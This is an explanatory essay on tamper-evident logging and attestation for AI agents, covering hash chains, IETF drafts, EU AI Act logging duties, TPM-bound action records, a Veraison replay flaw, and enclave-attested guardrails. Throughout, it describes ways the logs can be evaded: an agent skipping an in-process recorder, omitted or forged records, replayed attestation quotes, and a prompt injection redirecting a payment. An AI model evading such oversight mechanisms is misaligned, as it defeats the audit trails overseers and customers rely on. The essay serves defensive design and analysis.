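If the company had changed e₂, it would need a different ab that still produced R₃, and nobody knows how to find one. For 17,600 entries, a consistency proof takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, so even a small device can act as a witness. Real designs also prefix entries and inner nodes with different bytes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an entry.

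Neither proof shows what else is in the log, so the auditor still has to read every entry to confirm that the log contains no second payment to the supplier.

### Different logs for different readers

The company could also keep two logs, one with e₂ for the auditor and one without it for the tax office. Each log grows consistently and has valid signatures, so each reader's checks pass. Cryptographers call this equivocation, and a reader working alone can't detect it.

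If the company shows different versions of its log to the auditor and the tax office, they can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different roots for a log of 57 entries, both signed by the company, prove that it kept two versions. If the roots belong to logs of different lengths, the auditor and the tax office can demand a consistency proof between them, which the company can't produce.

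Witnesses can do this comparison in advance. Suppose there are n witnesses, the auditor accepts a root only if q of them have signed it, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting roots. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the company needs q signatures on each, so at least 2q − n witnesses must dishonestly sign both. With five witnesses, the company would need at least three dishonest ones if q = 4, but only one if q = 3.

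Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, records the certificates that identify websites in public Merkle-tree logs. Certificate authorities submit certificates to these logs, and website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues wanted readers to exchange the signed roots they had seen, but left the method for a later document. Far fewer people have a reason to watch one company's invoices than to watch these logs, and the company won't want to publish its invoices.

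The Checkpointed Local Log, a draft hosted by the IETF (2026), keeps the log entries private on the operator's machine and sends out only checkpoints, which are short signed commitments to the entire history. A witness checks that each checkpoint is consistent with the one before. According to the draft, registering every record with a central service would be impractical for an agent that produces thousands a day.

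Some devices can't reach a witness because they work offline or a policy forbids outside contact. The IETF draft *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026) is meant for such devices when they also have little computing power. It requires one hash per record instead of one signature, which takes less computation, and a checker can verify the records without a key and without reading their contents. But until the device's latest hash reaches someone else, whoever controls the device can alter the log and recompute its hashes.

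### halo-record

*halo-record* is a free Python package that implements the chain from the invoice example. PyPI's *recent updates for halo-record* (2026) dates version 0.1.1 to 12 June 2026, and the package drew wider attention in July and August. Its developer, Brian Kuan, previously worked at the compliance company Vanta. He wants firms that sell agents to give customers a log they can check, instead of a written assurance.

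The operator adds one line of code around the agent, and *halo-record* then records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. According to its documentation, it uses RFC 8785 and SHA-256 and starts the chain with 64 zeros. Checking the chain requires no key. The log contains a hash and a redacted summary instead of a call's raw arguments. If the bank gives the auditor a copy of the payment order, the auditor can hash it and look for a match. But a hash doesn't hide a value with few possibilities. If a reader knows everything except the amount, and the amount is below 10,000 euros, a laptop can try all one million amounts in cents within seconds.

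In *Show HN*, a July post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Kuan (brian_kuan) explained that the recorder runs inside the agent's process. A proxy between the agent and the language model would miss the database reads, file writes and emails that the agent's code handles directly. But running inside the process also lets the operator, or an agent that can change its own code, skip the recorder.

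An unwitnessed hash chain exposes accidental damage and careless edits, but it can't prove that the operator hasn't changed, reordered or deleted entries. The documentation claims that a chain in the operator's own hands proves integrity, meaning that nobody changed or reordered the entries, but not completeness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* repeats this claim. However, the operator could edit an entry and re-seal the chain just as easily as delete one, as a Hacker News reader suggested.

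With a witness, the package does what the invoice example requires. The operator's software periodically sends the witness the record count and the latest hash, and a later command compares the log with them. Kuan notes that a customer who expects these checkpoints will also notice when one doesn't arrive. However, a witness run by the vendor doesn't protect the customer. Another reader objected that no well-known organisation was running a witness. Kuan agreed, and he hopes to finance the project by offering one himself. He told Help Net Security that the users so far were mostly engineers and security researchers trying the software out.

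Even a witnessed log covers only the program that contains the recorder. One reader pointed out that a vendor could keep a perfect log of the agreed work and separately copy the customer's data.

### Four internet drafts

Several people have proposed common formats for such logs as internet drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. Each of the four drafts below has its first author's surname after "draft-" in the file name, as in "draft-stone-aivs-01". Drafts that an IETF working group has adopted normally have "ietf" there instead, so these four are still individual proposals.

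*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs the log of one session into a single file together with a program that checks it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record for each step that an agent takes. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format that preserves the whole exchange between an agent, its users and its tools. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adds an independent custodian who registers the operator's records.

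| Draft | What it records | Who signs | How it treats omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Tool calls with their inputs and outputs | The holder of the session's key, once per session; optional | Counts the chain as complete, but concedes that the logger can fabricate it |
| Sharif | Calls, responses, decisions, delegations and errors, with hashes of their contents | The agent or a separate recorder, for each record; optional | Forbids gaps and recommends a closing record with a count |
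| Birkholz and colleagues | Messages, tool calls, results and available reasoning | The recording party, once per session or checkpoint | Warns that an agent recording itself can omit entries |
| Emirdag | Payments, contracts and other consequential actions | The operator signs each record, and the custodian signs a receipt | The custodian rejects gaps in the numbering |

The drafts differ in how much of a record the cryptography protects. In AIVS, the hash of each row covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. It leaves out the inputs and outputs so that an operator can shorten or redact them later without breaking the chain. But the supplier's account number is an input, so somebody could replace it a week after the payment and every hash and signature would still pass. AIVS therefore fails to meet Stone's goal of letting a checker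 detect a change to any action. Stone also promises cryptographic proof of the exact JavaScript code that an agent ran, but that code is in an unprotected field too.

The checking procedure in AIVS has another gap. The software verifies the rows and then the signature on a hash of the session, but the listed steps don't include recomputing that hash from the rows and comparing it with the signed one. A program that followed only these steps would accept a log even if someone without the signing key had cut off its last row. An implementer can easily add the comparison.

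AIVS's canonical form sorts the field names and removes spaces, but it doesn't specify how to write numbers. Python normally writes a time that falls on a whole second as 1710252645.0, and JavaScript writes it as 1710252645. A phone app could therefore report an intact log from a laptop as broken. The checking program included in the file avoids this problem, but it needs Python, which phones usually don't have. The party under examination also supplies that program and could have altered it to report success. Stone offers a separate copy of the checker for organisations that don't run programs from incoming files.

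In Sharif's design, the software hashes the complete previous record, including a hash of the parameters sent to the tool, so a later change to the account number's hash would show. The last record has no successor to protect it, so without a signature anyone with access to the file can edit that record. Instead of chaining records, Birkholz and colleagues sign the whole conversation, including the contents of its tool calls. The auditor can then read the account number directly from the signed data, but so can anyone else who receives the file. The signature can't reveal changes made before signing, and a longer session leaves more time to make them.

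Sharif requires agents in high-risk systems to write one record before a payment and another after it. If the agent crashes in between, the auditor finds an authorisation without an outcome and knows to ask the bank about that payment. An agent that writes neither record leaves no such trace. Sharif recommends a separate recorder for agents with stronger identities, arguing that whoever runs it has no incentive to omit anything. But if the company running the agent also runs the recorder, the company still has the same incentive to omit records.

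The same draft lets the operator replace a record with a "tombstone" when a person exercises the right to erasure under EU data protection law. The tombstone's hash doesn't match the one stored in the next record, so the tombstone includes the original record's hash, and checkers accept the break. It states a reason for the deletion but contains no signature from the person who asked for it, so the company could also use a tombstone to remove the details of the invoice payment. The time and type of the action would survive, which limits the damage from such abuse.

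Emirdag's profile is the only one of the four that requires an outside party. It builds on SCITT, an IETF design for registering signed statements about products such as software. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out the general design, which became a standards-track IETF document, RFC 9943, in June. The agent profile itself lapses on 15 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it. In the invoice example, it would work as follows:

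1. The company's software records the payment, replaces sensitive details with hashes, adds the next sequence number and signs the record.
2. The custodian checks the signature, the link to the previous record and the sequence number. It also checks that the software captured the record no more than 300 seconds before submitting it.
3. The custodian adds the record to its copy of the chain and issues a signed receipt with the chain hash, the sequence number and the time of admission.
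4. The auditor checks the record and the receipt without the company's help.

The custodian's log improves on a log that the company keeps alone in two ways. If the company later deleted or changed the record, its log would contradict the custodian's. If it invented the record the night before the audit, the admission time would show the delay.

The sequence numbers are less useful against omissions. Emirdag argues that a gap is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the actions. That is true if the action already has a number when its record is suppressed. But the profile allows either the company's own software to assign the numbers or the custodian to assign them when it admits the records. In both cases, a payment that never enters the queue gets no number, so the records before and after it are still numbered 56 and 57, with no gap. The company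 is required to record every consequential action, but the custodian can't check that it does, because it can't see the bank account.

The chain hash in the receipt ties the payment to one position in the chain. Emirdag describes it as equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof, but to confirm that a much later head still covers the payment, the auditor needs data from every record in between, while a Merkle tree would require only a few hundred bytes. The promise that two readers can't receive different versions also depends on the custodian's honesty, and Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian and an operator who collude can fabricate or suppress evidence.

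People sometimes claim more for these formats than the drafts do. Slides for an IETF meeting described the conversation format as providing "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". In the August draft, Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature doesn't guarantee truthful contents. Stone makes a similar concession about AIVS and recommends running the logger separately from the agent when the stakes are high.

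### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

All four drafts cite the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as a reason for keeping such logs. The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications or filter job applicants. An agent that only pays invoices doesn't count as high-risk.

According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, Article 12 says a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, so notes an employee keeps manually aren't enough. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 13 requires the provider to explain how that organisation can collect and interpret the logs. Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum retention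 period of six months.

Article 12 doesn't prescribe a general format or require tamper-proof logs. An ordinary text file that the system writes automatically could meet its wording, even if an administrator can edit it without leaving a trace. The Help Net Security contributor argues that such a log would have no value as evidence, but he is developing a product that signs agent logs. An editable log may still be useful for finding faults when nobody suspects the operator.

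The drafts sometimes make the law sound stricter than it is. Emirdag summarises Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging". Sharif writes that its second paragraph requires logs to conform to recognised standards, whereas Help Net Security describes that paragraph as a list of the three purposes. The February version of the conversation draft supports Help Net Security's reading, since Birkholz and colleagues quote the paragraph's first item as identifying situations that may result in risk. They also say that every framework they examined protects logs against unauthorised changes, but they quote no such rule from the AI Act. The rules they quote come from standards for payment cards, US government cloud services and service organisations, and from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

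Some of the deadlines in these sources are out of date. Sharif's draft of 19 August 2026 still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, but an amending law took effect on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

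Technical standards could settle the question of tampering before then. In April 2026, Help Net Security identified two candidates: prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, an international draft on AI system logging. Sharif describes them as standards for transparency and for the life cycle of AI systems, but ISO's title for 24970 is "AI system logging". Sharif's August draft still cites the European document with the prefix "pr", which marks a standard that hasn't received final approval.

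## An action record bound to a security chip: the Action Evidence Package experiments

An operator could rewrite a hash in its own log file, so the hash is safer in a security chip (TPM), either in a start-up register or in a signed quote. In two 2026 preprints, Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute in Tallinn used both places to tie an AI agent's action record to the state of the machine that produced it. When he replaced the reported outcome with a different one, the evidence failed verification. But the software under suspicion still supplies the hash, so the tests don't establish whether a reported outcome is true.

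### What the package contains

Sokolov calls his signed action record an Action Evidence Package (AEP). It lists the action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, adds a compact form that contains mainly hashes. He last revised this internet draft on 31 August. Its example is a payment, in which a person approves a mandate that lets a program pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before an expiry time. For the invoice of 4,200 euros, the compact form would contain these hashes:

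| Hash of | In the invoice example | Who else could hold the original |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | The manager's mandate | The manager |
| The action | The payment order | The bank |
| The outcome | The bank's reply | The bank |
| The platform evidence | The TPM quote or the verifier's result | The verifier |

As with *halo-record*, the auditor can hash the bank's copy of the payment order and look for a match. But the draft doesn't yet specify an encoding, so a bank's server and an auditor's phone have no common rule.

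In the June revision, Sokolov described the package as "append-only". By August he had dropped the term and acknowledged that a hash chain alone doesn't prevent truncation or equivocation.

### Two places for the outcome's hash

A quote has a field for data that the caller supplies, which TPM documents call qualifying data. To bind an outcome there, the laptop and the verifier take four steps:

1. The verifier sends the laptop a nonce, n.
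2. The agent's software hashes the outcome and combines the hash with the nonce, for example as q = H(H(outcome) || n).
3. The TPM signs a quote that contains q and a hash of the selected registers.
4. The verifier receives the record and the quote, computes q for itself and compares the two values.

If the company later changes 4,200 euros to 3,200 in the record, the verifier computes a different q. The company can't put the new q into the existing quote without invalidating the TPM's signature.

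Sokolov used a register instead in his second experiment. The software extends the register with the outcome's hash and then requests a quote. He used registers 1 to 4, each of which started as 32 zero bytes (written 0³² here):

- P₁ = H(0³² || H("firmware-v1"))
- P₂ = H(0³² || H("bootloader-v1"))
- P₃ = H(0³² || H("kernel-v1"))
- P₄ = H(0³² || H(outcome))
- composite = H(P₁ || P₂ || P₃ || P₄)

The outcome's hash began with 15dc47e8, and the composite began with 7abe4f43. When Sokolov extended register 4 with the hash of "a DIFFERENT fabricated summary", the composite began with 71085fd1 instead.

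As the formulas show, the first three registers held hashes of short labels, not of real firmware or a real kernel. The experiment could therefore test the arithmetic and the data formats, but not whether a laptop measures its software correctly during startup.

The quote contains only the composite, so a mismatch doesn't show which register changed. A verifier that receives only the quote can't tell an altered kernel from an altered outcome. The difference matters to an auditor, who would need the individual register values or a log of the measurements to detect it.

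### The first experiment

In the first experiment, Sokolov bound the outcome through the qualifying data. He used one workstation and swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. Registers 0 to 3 held the simulated start-up measurements, including a made-up hash in register 3 that stood for the AI model. A small program, used in place of a full verifier, checked the signature and the qualifying data with a standard TPM tool, then compared the registers with a saved good state.

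| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | Put a different hash in register 3, as if the operator had swapped the model | Contested |
| C | Submitted the quote from case A in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Presented the quote from case A with a different outcome | Rejected |

In case B, the model has been swapped, and correctly signed records can't reveal this. The register shows the swap if trustworthy software measures the model file before loading it. Sokolov's experiment did not include this measurement.

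Case C and the forged outcome fail the same check because the nonce and the outcome's hash both go into the qualifying data. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the quote is old or the outcome was swapped. The verifier could distinguish the two cases by recomputing q with nonces it issued earlier. If one of them produces a match, the quote is old and the outcome is the original one.

An auditor usually can't check an outcome by running the same model on the same invoice again, because the model's output can vary. Sokolov notes that an exact repeat would require measuring the sampling settings and the random-number generator's starting state. The calculation would also have to run on the same numerical set-up, because parallel processors can add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

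### Authorised or not, attested or not

The words in the verdict column cover only the platform. Sokolov pairs them with a separate verdict on authority:

| Part of the verdict | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authorised | A valid authority covered the action at the time |
| | Unauthorised | The authority was missing, invalid or revoked |
| | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete or ambiguous to decide |
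| Platform | Attested | The measurements match the reference values |
| | Contested | The measurements contradict the reference values |
| | Expired | The evidence is too old, or a key or reference value has lapsed |

This gives nine combinations. The experiment covered three of them, because Sokolov's invented record was always authorised. He considers (Authorised, Contested) the most interesting failure. In the invoice example, this would mean that the manager approved the payment and the record is in order, but the laptop was running a different model from the one the company declared.

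Keeping the two parts separate prevents the common mistake of assuming that a healthy machine is authorised to act. In the August draft, Sokolov gives the example of a program that attaches the wrong mandate to a payment or reuses an earlier payment's identifier. The platform check can still pass even though the payment is unauthorised.

However, the authority verdict depends on what the record contains. If the manager signed the mandate with a key that the agent can't use, the auditor has good evidence that the approval is real, but the signature doesn't show whether the payment stayed within the mandate. Suppose a prompt injection sends the money to a stranger's account while the record names the supplier. The verdict is still (Authorised, Attested). Sokolov assigns the relying party the job of comparing the record with the order that reached the bank, which would reveal the difference.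 A bank acting as the relying party already has the order, but the auditor with the phone has to ask for it.

### The run through Veraison

A checking program that the experimenter wrote for his own evidence isn't much of a test, and the second preprint replaces it with Veraison. This open-source verifier originated at the chip designer Arm, which donated it to the Confidential Computing Consortium, part of the Linux Foundation. It judges evidence from many kinds of device, and as *TrustMee* (2026) explains, it divides the work into a plugin for each kind. Veraison calls these plugins schemes. Sokolov used tpm-enacttrust, a scheme for TPM quotes, as follows:

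1. He registered the public half of the attestation key and the expected composite with Veraison, both under the same device identifier.
2. He opened a session, and Veraison issued a 32-byte nonce.
3. The emulated TPM signed a quote over registers 1 to 4, with the outcome's hash in register 4 and the nonce as the qualifying data.
4. He submitted the device identifier, the quote and the signature, and Veraison returned a signed attestation result.

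The result gives an overall status and a set of scores, including one for the software that the device has loaded:

| Case | Overall status | Score for loaded software |
|---|---|---|
| Good record | Affirming | 2 |
| Different outcome in register 4 | Contraindicated | 33 |
| One byte changed in the signed data | Contraindicated | 99 |

Veraison therefore accepted the good record and rejected the other two. For the one with the changed byte, it also reported that the signature check had failed. Sokolov repeated the two main checks on the good record with a separate program and got the same results.

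The scores could still mislead a relying party. In the draft standard that defines them, values from 32 to 95 are warnings and values from 96 to 127 are contraindications. The swapped outcome scored 33, a warning, although its overall status was contraindicated. A bank whose software checked only the score and tolerated warnings might accept the swapped outcome. If the software checked only the status, it couldn't distinguish a wrong measurement from a broken signature. Sokolov intended to ask Veraison's maintainers about the mismatch.

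This run also covered less of the platform than the first experiment. Register 3 now held a label for the kernel, and none of the four registers held a measurement of the model. The swapped-model test, which was the main argument against ordinary signed logs, never went through Veraison. Sokolov also registered the key himself, so the run didn't require a manufacturer's certificate showing that the key came from a genuine chip.

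### Old quotes that still passed

The first experiment had an "Expired" verdict for replayed quotes, and Sokolov couldn't find a counterpart in Veraison. He searched the source code of tpm-enacttrust for any use of the quote's nonce and found none. The scheme checked the signature and the composite but never compared the nonce with the one Veraison had issued for the session.

The mistake was easy to overlook because Veraison copied the session's nonce into its signed result. Suppose the company submits a quote on Monday, when its laptop runs approved software. On Friday it installs an altered kernel, opens a new session and submits Monday's quote again. The signature is still valid and the composite still matches, so Veraison returns "affirming" along with Friday's nonce. An auditor would reasonably conclude that Veraison had checked the laptop's state on Friday.

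Sokolov describes an attacker who captures a good quote in transit. An operator under suspicion doesn't need to intercept anything, since the quotes come from its own machine. Including the outcome in a register limits how an old quote can be reused. Monday's quote contains Monday's outcome, so it fails if the verifier expects the outcome of a different payment. The company could still use it to claim that the laptop is in an approved state now, or to submit the same record twice.

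Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes. Three compared the nonces: psa-iot, for small devices with Arm processors; arm-cca, for Arm's protected virtual machines; and sevsnp, for AMD's. The fourth, parsec-tpm, is for TPMs, like tpm-enacttrust, and had the same gap. He ran only tpm-enacttrust, so his finding about parsec-tpm comes from the code alone.

Veraison's general framework issues the nonce but leaves each scheme to enforce it, and a nonce has no effect until some program compares it with the value in the evidence. Other standards work has concentrated on getting a nonce into the evidence. *Nonce-based Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Signing Requests (CSRs)* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), for example, addresses the freshness of evidence that devices attach when they apply for a certificate.

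The repair adds one line to tpm-enacttrust that extracts the nonce from the quote and makes it available to the verifier's policy. It also adds a short policy that compares this nonce with the session's nonce and changes the overall status to "contraindicated" if they differ. The policy has to convert one of the nonces before comparing them, because Veraison writes the two in slightly different text encodings.

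Sokolov tested the repaired version with a single quote. The quote passed in the session for which the TPM had made it, but Veraison rejected the same bytes when he sent them to a new session with a different nonce. Both released results for this test come from the repaired version. Sokolov states in the August draft that his earlier run submitted no old quote, so the evidence for the original version is the missing comparison in its code. That evidence is fairly conclusive, because a program that never reads the nonce can't reject a quote for having the wrong one.

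The policy changes only the overall status, so a replayed quote keeps its good score for loaded software. A relying party that reads only that score would still accept the quote.

Sokolov reported the problem to the Veraison project as issue 427 on 28 June 2026, the same day he published his test files. On 10 July a Veraison contributor opened pull request 432, a proposed change to the code, and a maintainer approved it. The change makes the quote's nonce available and adds tests for replayed quotes, but Sokolov notes that it doesn't include his policy. By that account, whoever runs Veraison still has to add a nonce comparison before old quotes fail. He reports the change as approved but not as merged. He also notes that the fault was in a reference scheme, not in a commercial service that people relied on.

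The published policy also requires the qualifying data to be exactly the session's nonce, whereas the first experiment combined the nonce with the outcome's hash. A Veraison server with this policy would therefore reject every such quote as old, including good ones. Its owner would have to extend the policy to compute the combined value from the record.

### Who supplies the hash

Sokolov compares the action record to an aircraft crew's logbook, and the hardware evidence to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison fits the sealing and opening, but not the source of the data. A flight recorder takes readings from sensors in the aircraft. A TPM has no sensors, so it relies on software to send it a hash and cannot check what the hash stands for.

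If the agent writes "paid" after the bank has rejected the payment, the agent's software hashes "paid", and the TPM signs a quote containing this hash and correct measurements of the approved software. Every check in both experiments would pass even though the statement is false, because output-binding only ties the statement to a laptop running the approved software.

Sokolov claims more than this in the second preprint, writing that a genuine TPM signature doesn't show whether the recorded outcome is the one that occurred, but that output-binding does. In the August draft, Sokolov takes the opposite position, that the binding doesn't turn a self-reported action or outcome into an independently observed fact. The August position is correct, because in both experiments only the reporting software observes the outcome.

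The hash may not even have come from the approved agent, since a clerk's script may also have access to the TPM. Sokolov acknowledges that the experiments bind the outcome's hash but not the key that signed the record. He suggests that the deployment measure the recording software or tie its key to the measured state. An auditor would then know which program produced the record and could examine how that program gets the outcome. A recorder that copies the bank's signed reply deserves more confidence than one that copies a sentence from the language model.

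The binding protects a record after the TPM has signed only if somebody outside the company notes when the quote arrived. The nonce shows that the TPM signed after the verifier issued it, but not how long after. The company could keep the nonce for a week, change the record, and have the TPM sign a new quote over the new version with the old nonce. The verifier can prevent this by accepting a quote only within seconds of sending the nonce, and keeping the result. The verifier then plays the same role as the witness for a hash chain. An auditor might also detect the delay from the quote's clock value, if they have another quote from the same laptop to compare it with.

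The auditor can answer more questions with output-binding used this way than with a signed log. The auditor learns that this exact record existed at about 14:00 and that a laptop with these measurements submitted it, so the company can't have invented the record the night before the audit.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

In the Veraison run, Sokolov registered the expected composite before he submitted the quote. The composite depends on the outcome's hash, so Veraison needed a value computed in advance from the outcome's exact bytes. This is possible for an invented record that never changes, but the exact bytes of an agent's outcome can hardly ever be known in advance.

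Even for a simple payment, the verifier may be unable to store a composite for every possible outcome. If the outcome is just "paid" or "rejected", the verifier needs two composites. If it also includes the time to the second, within a one-hour window, the verifier needs 2 × 3,600 = 7,200. If the bank adds a random transaction number, storing them all becomes impractical. The verifier can't list the possible outcomes in advance when an agent edits a document or answers a customer's email.

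The evidence is also weaker if the operator knows beforehand which hash the verifier expects. The operator could then put that hash in the register regardless of what the agent did, and the check would pass.

In the August draft, Sokolov attributes the fixed value to the constraints of the experiment and recommends a different procedure for real use. The verifier stores only the approved state from before the action, including the value p₀ of the register that will receive the record. The rest happens at checking time:

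1. The laptop's software hashes the complete record to get d and extends the register, which becomes p₁ = H(p₀ || d).
2. The TPM signs a quote over the selected registers. The qualifying data is a hash of the nonce together with d.
3. The verifier hashes the record that it received, computes p₁ for itself and combines it with the other registers' values.
4. It compares the resulting composite with the one in the quote, and separately checks the qualifying data.

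This works for any outcome. The register also accumulates records, which the qualifying data alone doesn't do. After a second payment the register holds p₂ = H(p₁ || d₂), and after 57 payments a single quote covers all 57 records. The verifier would need their hashes in order, which total 57 × 32 = 1,824 bytes. If the company deleted the twentieth record from its log, the recomputed value wouldn't match the quote. In effect, the TPM would hold the head of a hash chain where the operator can't rewrite it. Restarting the laptop clears the register, but the restart counter in the quote would show this.

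A payment that the software never measured leaves no trace in the register, so completeness still depends on the recorder. The verifier now accepts any outcome, so its approval doesn't show whether the outcome was plausible or permitted. Somebody has to compare the record with the mandate and the bank's data afterwards. Sokolov's reported runs don't include this procedure. The data format he sent to Veraison also has no place for a log of measurements, which the verifier would need to repeat the calculation.

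### An emulated chip and a single author

Both experiments used swtpm, a TPM emulator that keeps its keys in the host computer's files and memory. An administrator could copy the attestation key and sign any composite, including one for software that the machine never ran. Sokolov states that the results demonstrate a mechanism and give no hardware-rooted guarantee. Each case in the first experiment took less than a second with the emulator on a workstation, which doesn't show how many quotes a laptop's chip could issue for a busy agent. The replay finding doesn't depend on the emulation, because the comparison is missing from the verifier.

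The records were synthetic too. No language model chose an action, no tool carried one out, and no outside service sent a reply. Sokolov wrote both preprints and the internet draft alone. He had submitted the first preprint to an IEEE magazine, but no decision had been published. The change that Veraison's maintainer approved gives the replay finding some outside support. Sokolov published the scripts, evidence and results of the Veraison run, so others can repeat it, but they have to ask him for the files for the first experiment.

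The August draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 4 March 2027. In it, Sokolov asks whether existing mechanisms already cover the pattern. He calls Veraison a "conformant" verifier in the second preprint, but in the draft he explicitly makes no claim that Veraison, the experiment or the AEP format conforms to a standard. A file type for AEPs was added to the public registry of media types on 17 August. The registration reserves a name and, as Sokolov notes, doesn't imply that anybody reviewed the format.

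Sokolov prepared a laptop with a physical STMicroelectronics TPM and planned to test it with Veraison's maintainers at an IETF hackathon in Vienna on 18 and 19 July 2026. Slides from the event (IETF, 2026) describe different Veraison work, on a format for requesting reference values and endorsements. Six weeks after the hackathon, the August draft still reported only the emulated TPM. A successful test on the physical chip would show that the attestation key can stay out of the operator's reach. Sokolov says that even then, the quote would prove only that the supplied hash contributed to the signed state.

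## Proving which code handled a request: Proof-of-Guardrail

Sokolov's experiments showed the verifier what the machine had loaded, but not which program had submitted the outcome's hash. A designer can fix this by having a public program between the agent and its users compute the hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety filters. Its system can show that a particular filter program ran while an agent produced an answer. It doesn't measure the agent, the language models or the tools, so it can't show that the answer is safe or that the agent did what it reported in the answer.

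A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers, either against fixed rules or with a second model. People who use an agent as an online service, such as a Telegram bot, have to trust the developer's claim that it has a guardrail. The developer may have misconfigured the guardrail or left it out. An inspector could check, but developers want to keep their system prompts secret, and there may be no inspector whom all users trust.

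Suppose the company in the invoice example hires a bookkeeping agent from an outside developer. The developer is now the operator, and the company is a user that wants evidence.

### How an answer gets its proof

The system runs in an AWS Nitro enclave, a TEE on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is closed even to the customer who rents the server, in this case the developer. An answer gets its proof in five steps:

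1. The developer starts the enclave from a public image, the wrapper. It contains a minimal Linux system, the filter and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. AWS's platform hashes the image as it loads, which gives the measurement m.
2. The developer loads the private part of the agent, such as its system prompt. This happens after the measurement, so m doesn't depend on it.
3. The user sends a question, x. OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave, and this proxy applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
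4. When the answer r is ready, the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the enclave's security module for a signed document that contains m and d.
5. The user receives the answer and the document.

The value d is in a field for outside data, like the qualifying data in a TPM quote. Because m identifies the program that fills this field, anyone can read that program's source code and see how it obtains the answer.

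### What the user checks

The user first verifies the signature by following a chain of certificates up to AWS's own. Until this check passes, m and d could be numbers the developer made up.

Next, the user compares m with the expected measurement, which anyone can compute by building the wrapper from its published source. A match shows that the enclave loaded this exact filter code. Finally, the user hashes the question and the answer and compares the result with d to check that the document belongs to this exchange.

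The three checks take about 5 milliseconds and need no connection to AWS or the developer. But building an enclave image requires a computer with the right tools, so a phone user would probably have to rely on a measurement someone else computed. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also has phones check a server's code.

Jin and colleagues simulated one attack against each check:

| Change | Check that failed | Detected |
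|---|---|---|
| A line of the filter's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte in the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Hash | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the software performs the checks correctly. They don't cover attempts by a developer to bypass the wrapper without changing it.

The Telegram version gives weaker evidence than the general design. When a user asks for proof, the agent sends its answer to an attestation server inside the enclave, and the hash covers the answer but not the question. If the agent once replied "Yes, you can pay this" about a genuine invoice, the developer, who controls the chat account, could reuse that reply and its attestation document to answer a question about a fraudulent invoice, and every check would pass.

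In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new crypto token. The displayed answer and the text in the signed data both begin with "No" but continue in different words. The agent apparently wrote its answer twice, once for the attestation server and once for the chat. A user who hashed the displayed message would therefore get a mismatch even without an attack. The message also includes the line "tee_verified: true", which proves nothing because any bot can write it. Only the full signed document counts as evidence, and the proxy attaches it without passing it through the language model.

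### Delay and price

Jin and colleagues tested two filters: Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact checker that searches the web for evidence about each claim.

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
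| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows, but the mean of all four is about 30%. The percentages are rough because the times varied a lot (2,828 ms has a spread of 1,663 ms). Across all the rows for each test, the enclave makes the user wait about 0.9 seconds longer with Llama Guard and 4.9 seconds longer with Loki. Signing the document takes another 98 milliseconds. These delays are tolerable for a chatbot, since most of the waiting comes from the models and the web searches.

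The price rises much more. Running OpenClaw in the enclave requires a server that costs $0.192 an hour, while a $0.0104 server is enough without the enclave. That is 18.5 times as much, or about $138 for a 30-day month instead of $7.50, mainly because the whole system, including its Linux kernel, has to fit in the enclave's memory. A company that sells bookkeeping could easily afford this, but the price might deter a hobbyist who runs a free bot.

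### What stays outside the measurement

The system deliberately leaves the developer's part of the agent unmeasured to keep it secret. The measurement is therefore the same whether the developer writes a system prompt instructing the agent to check invoices carefully or to recommend a relative's firm.

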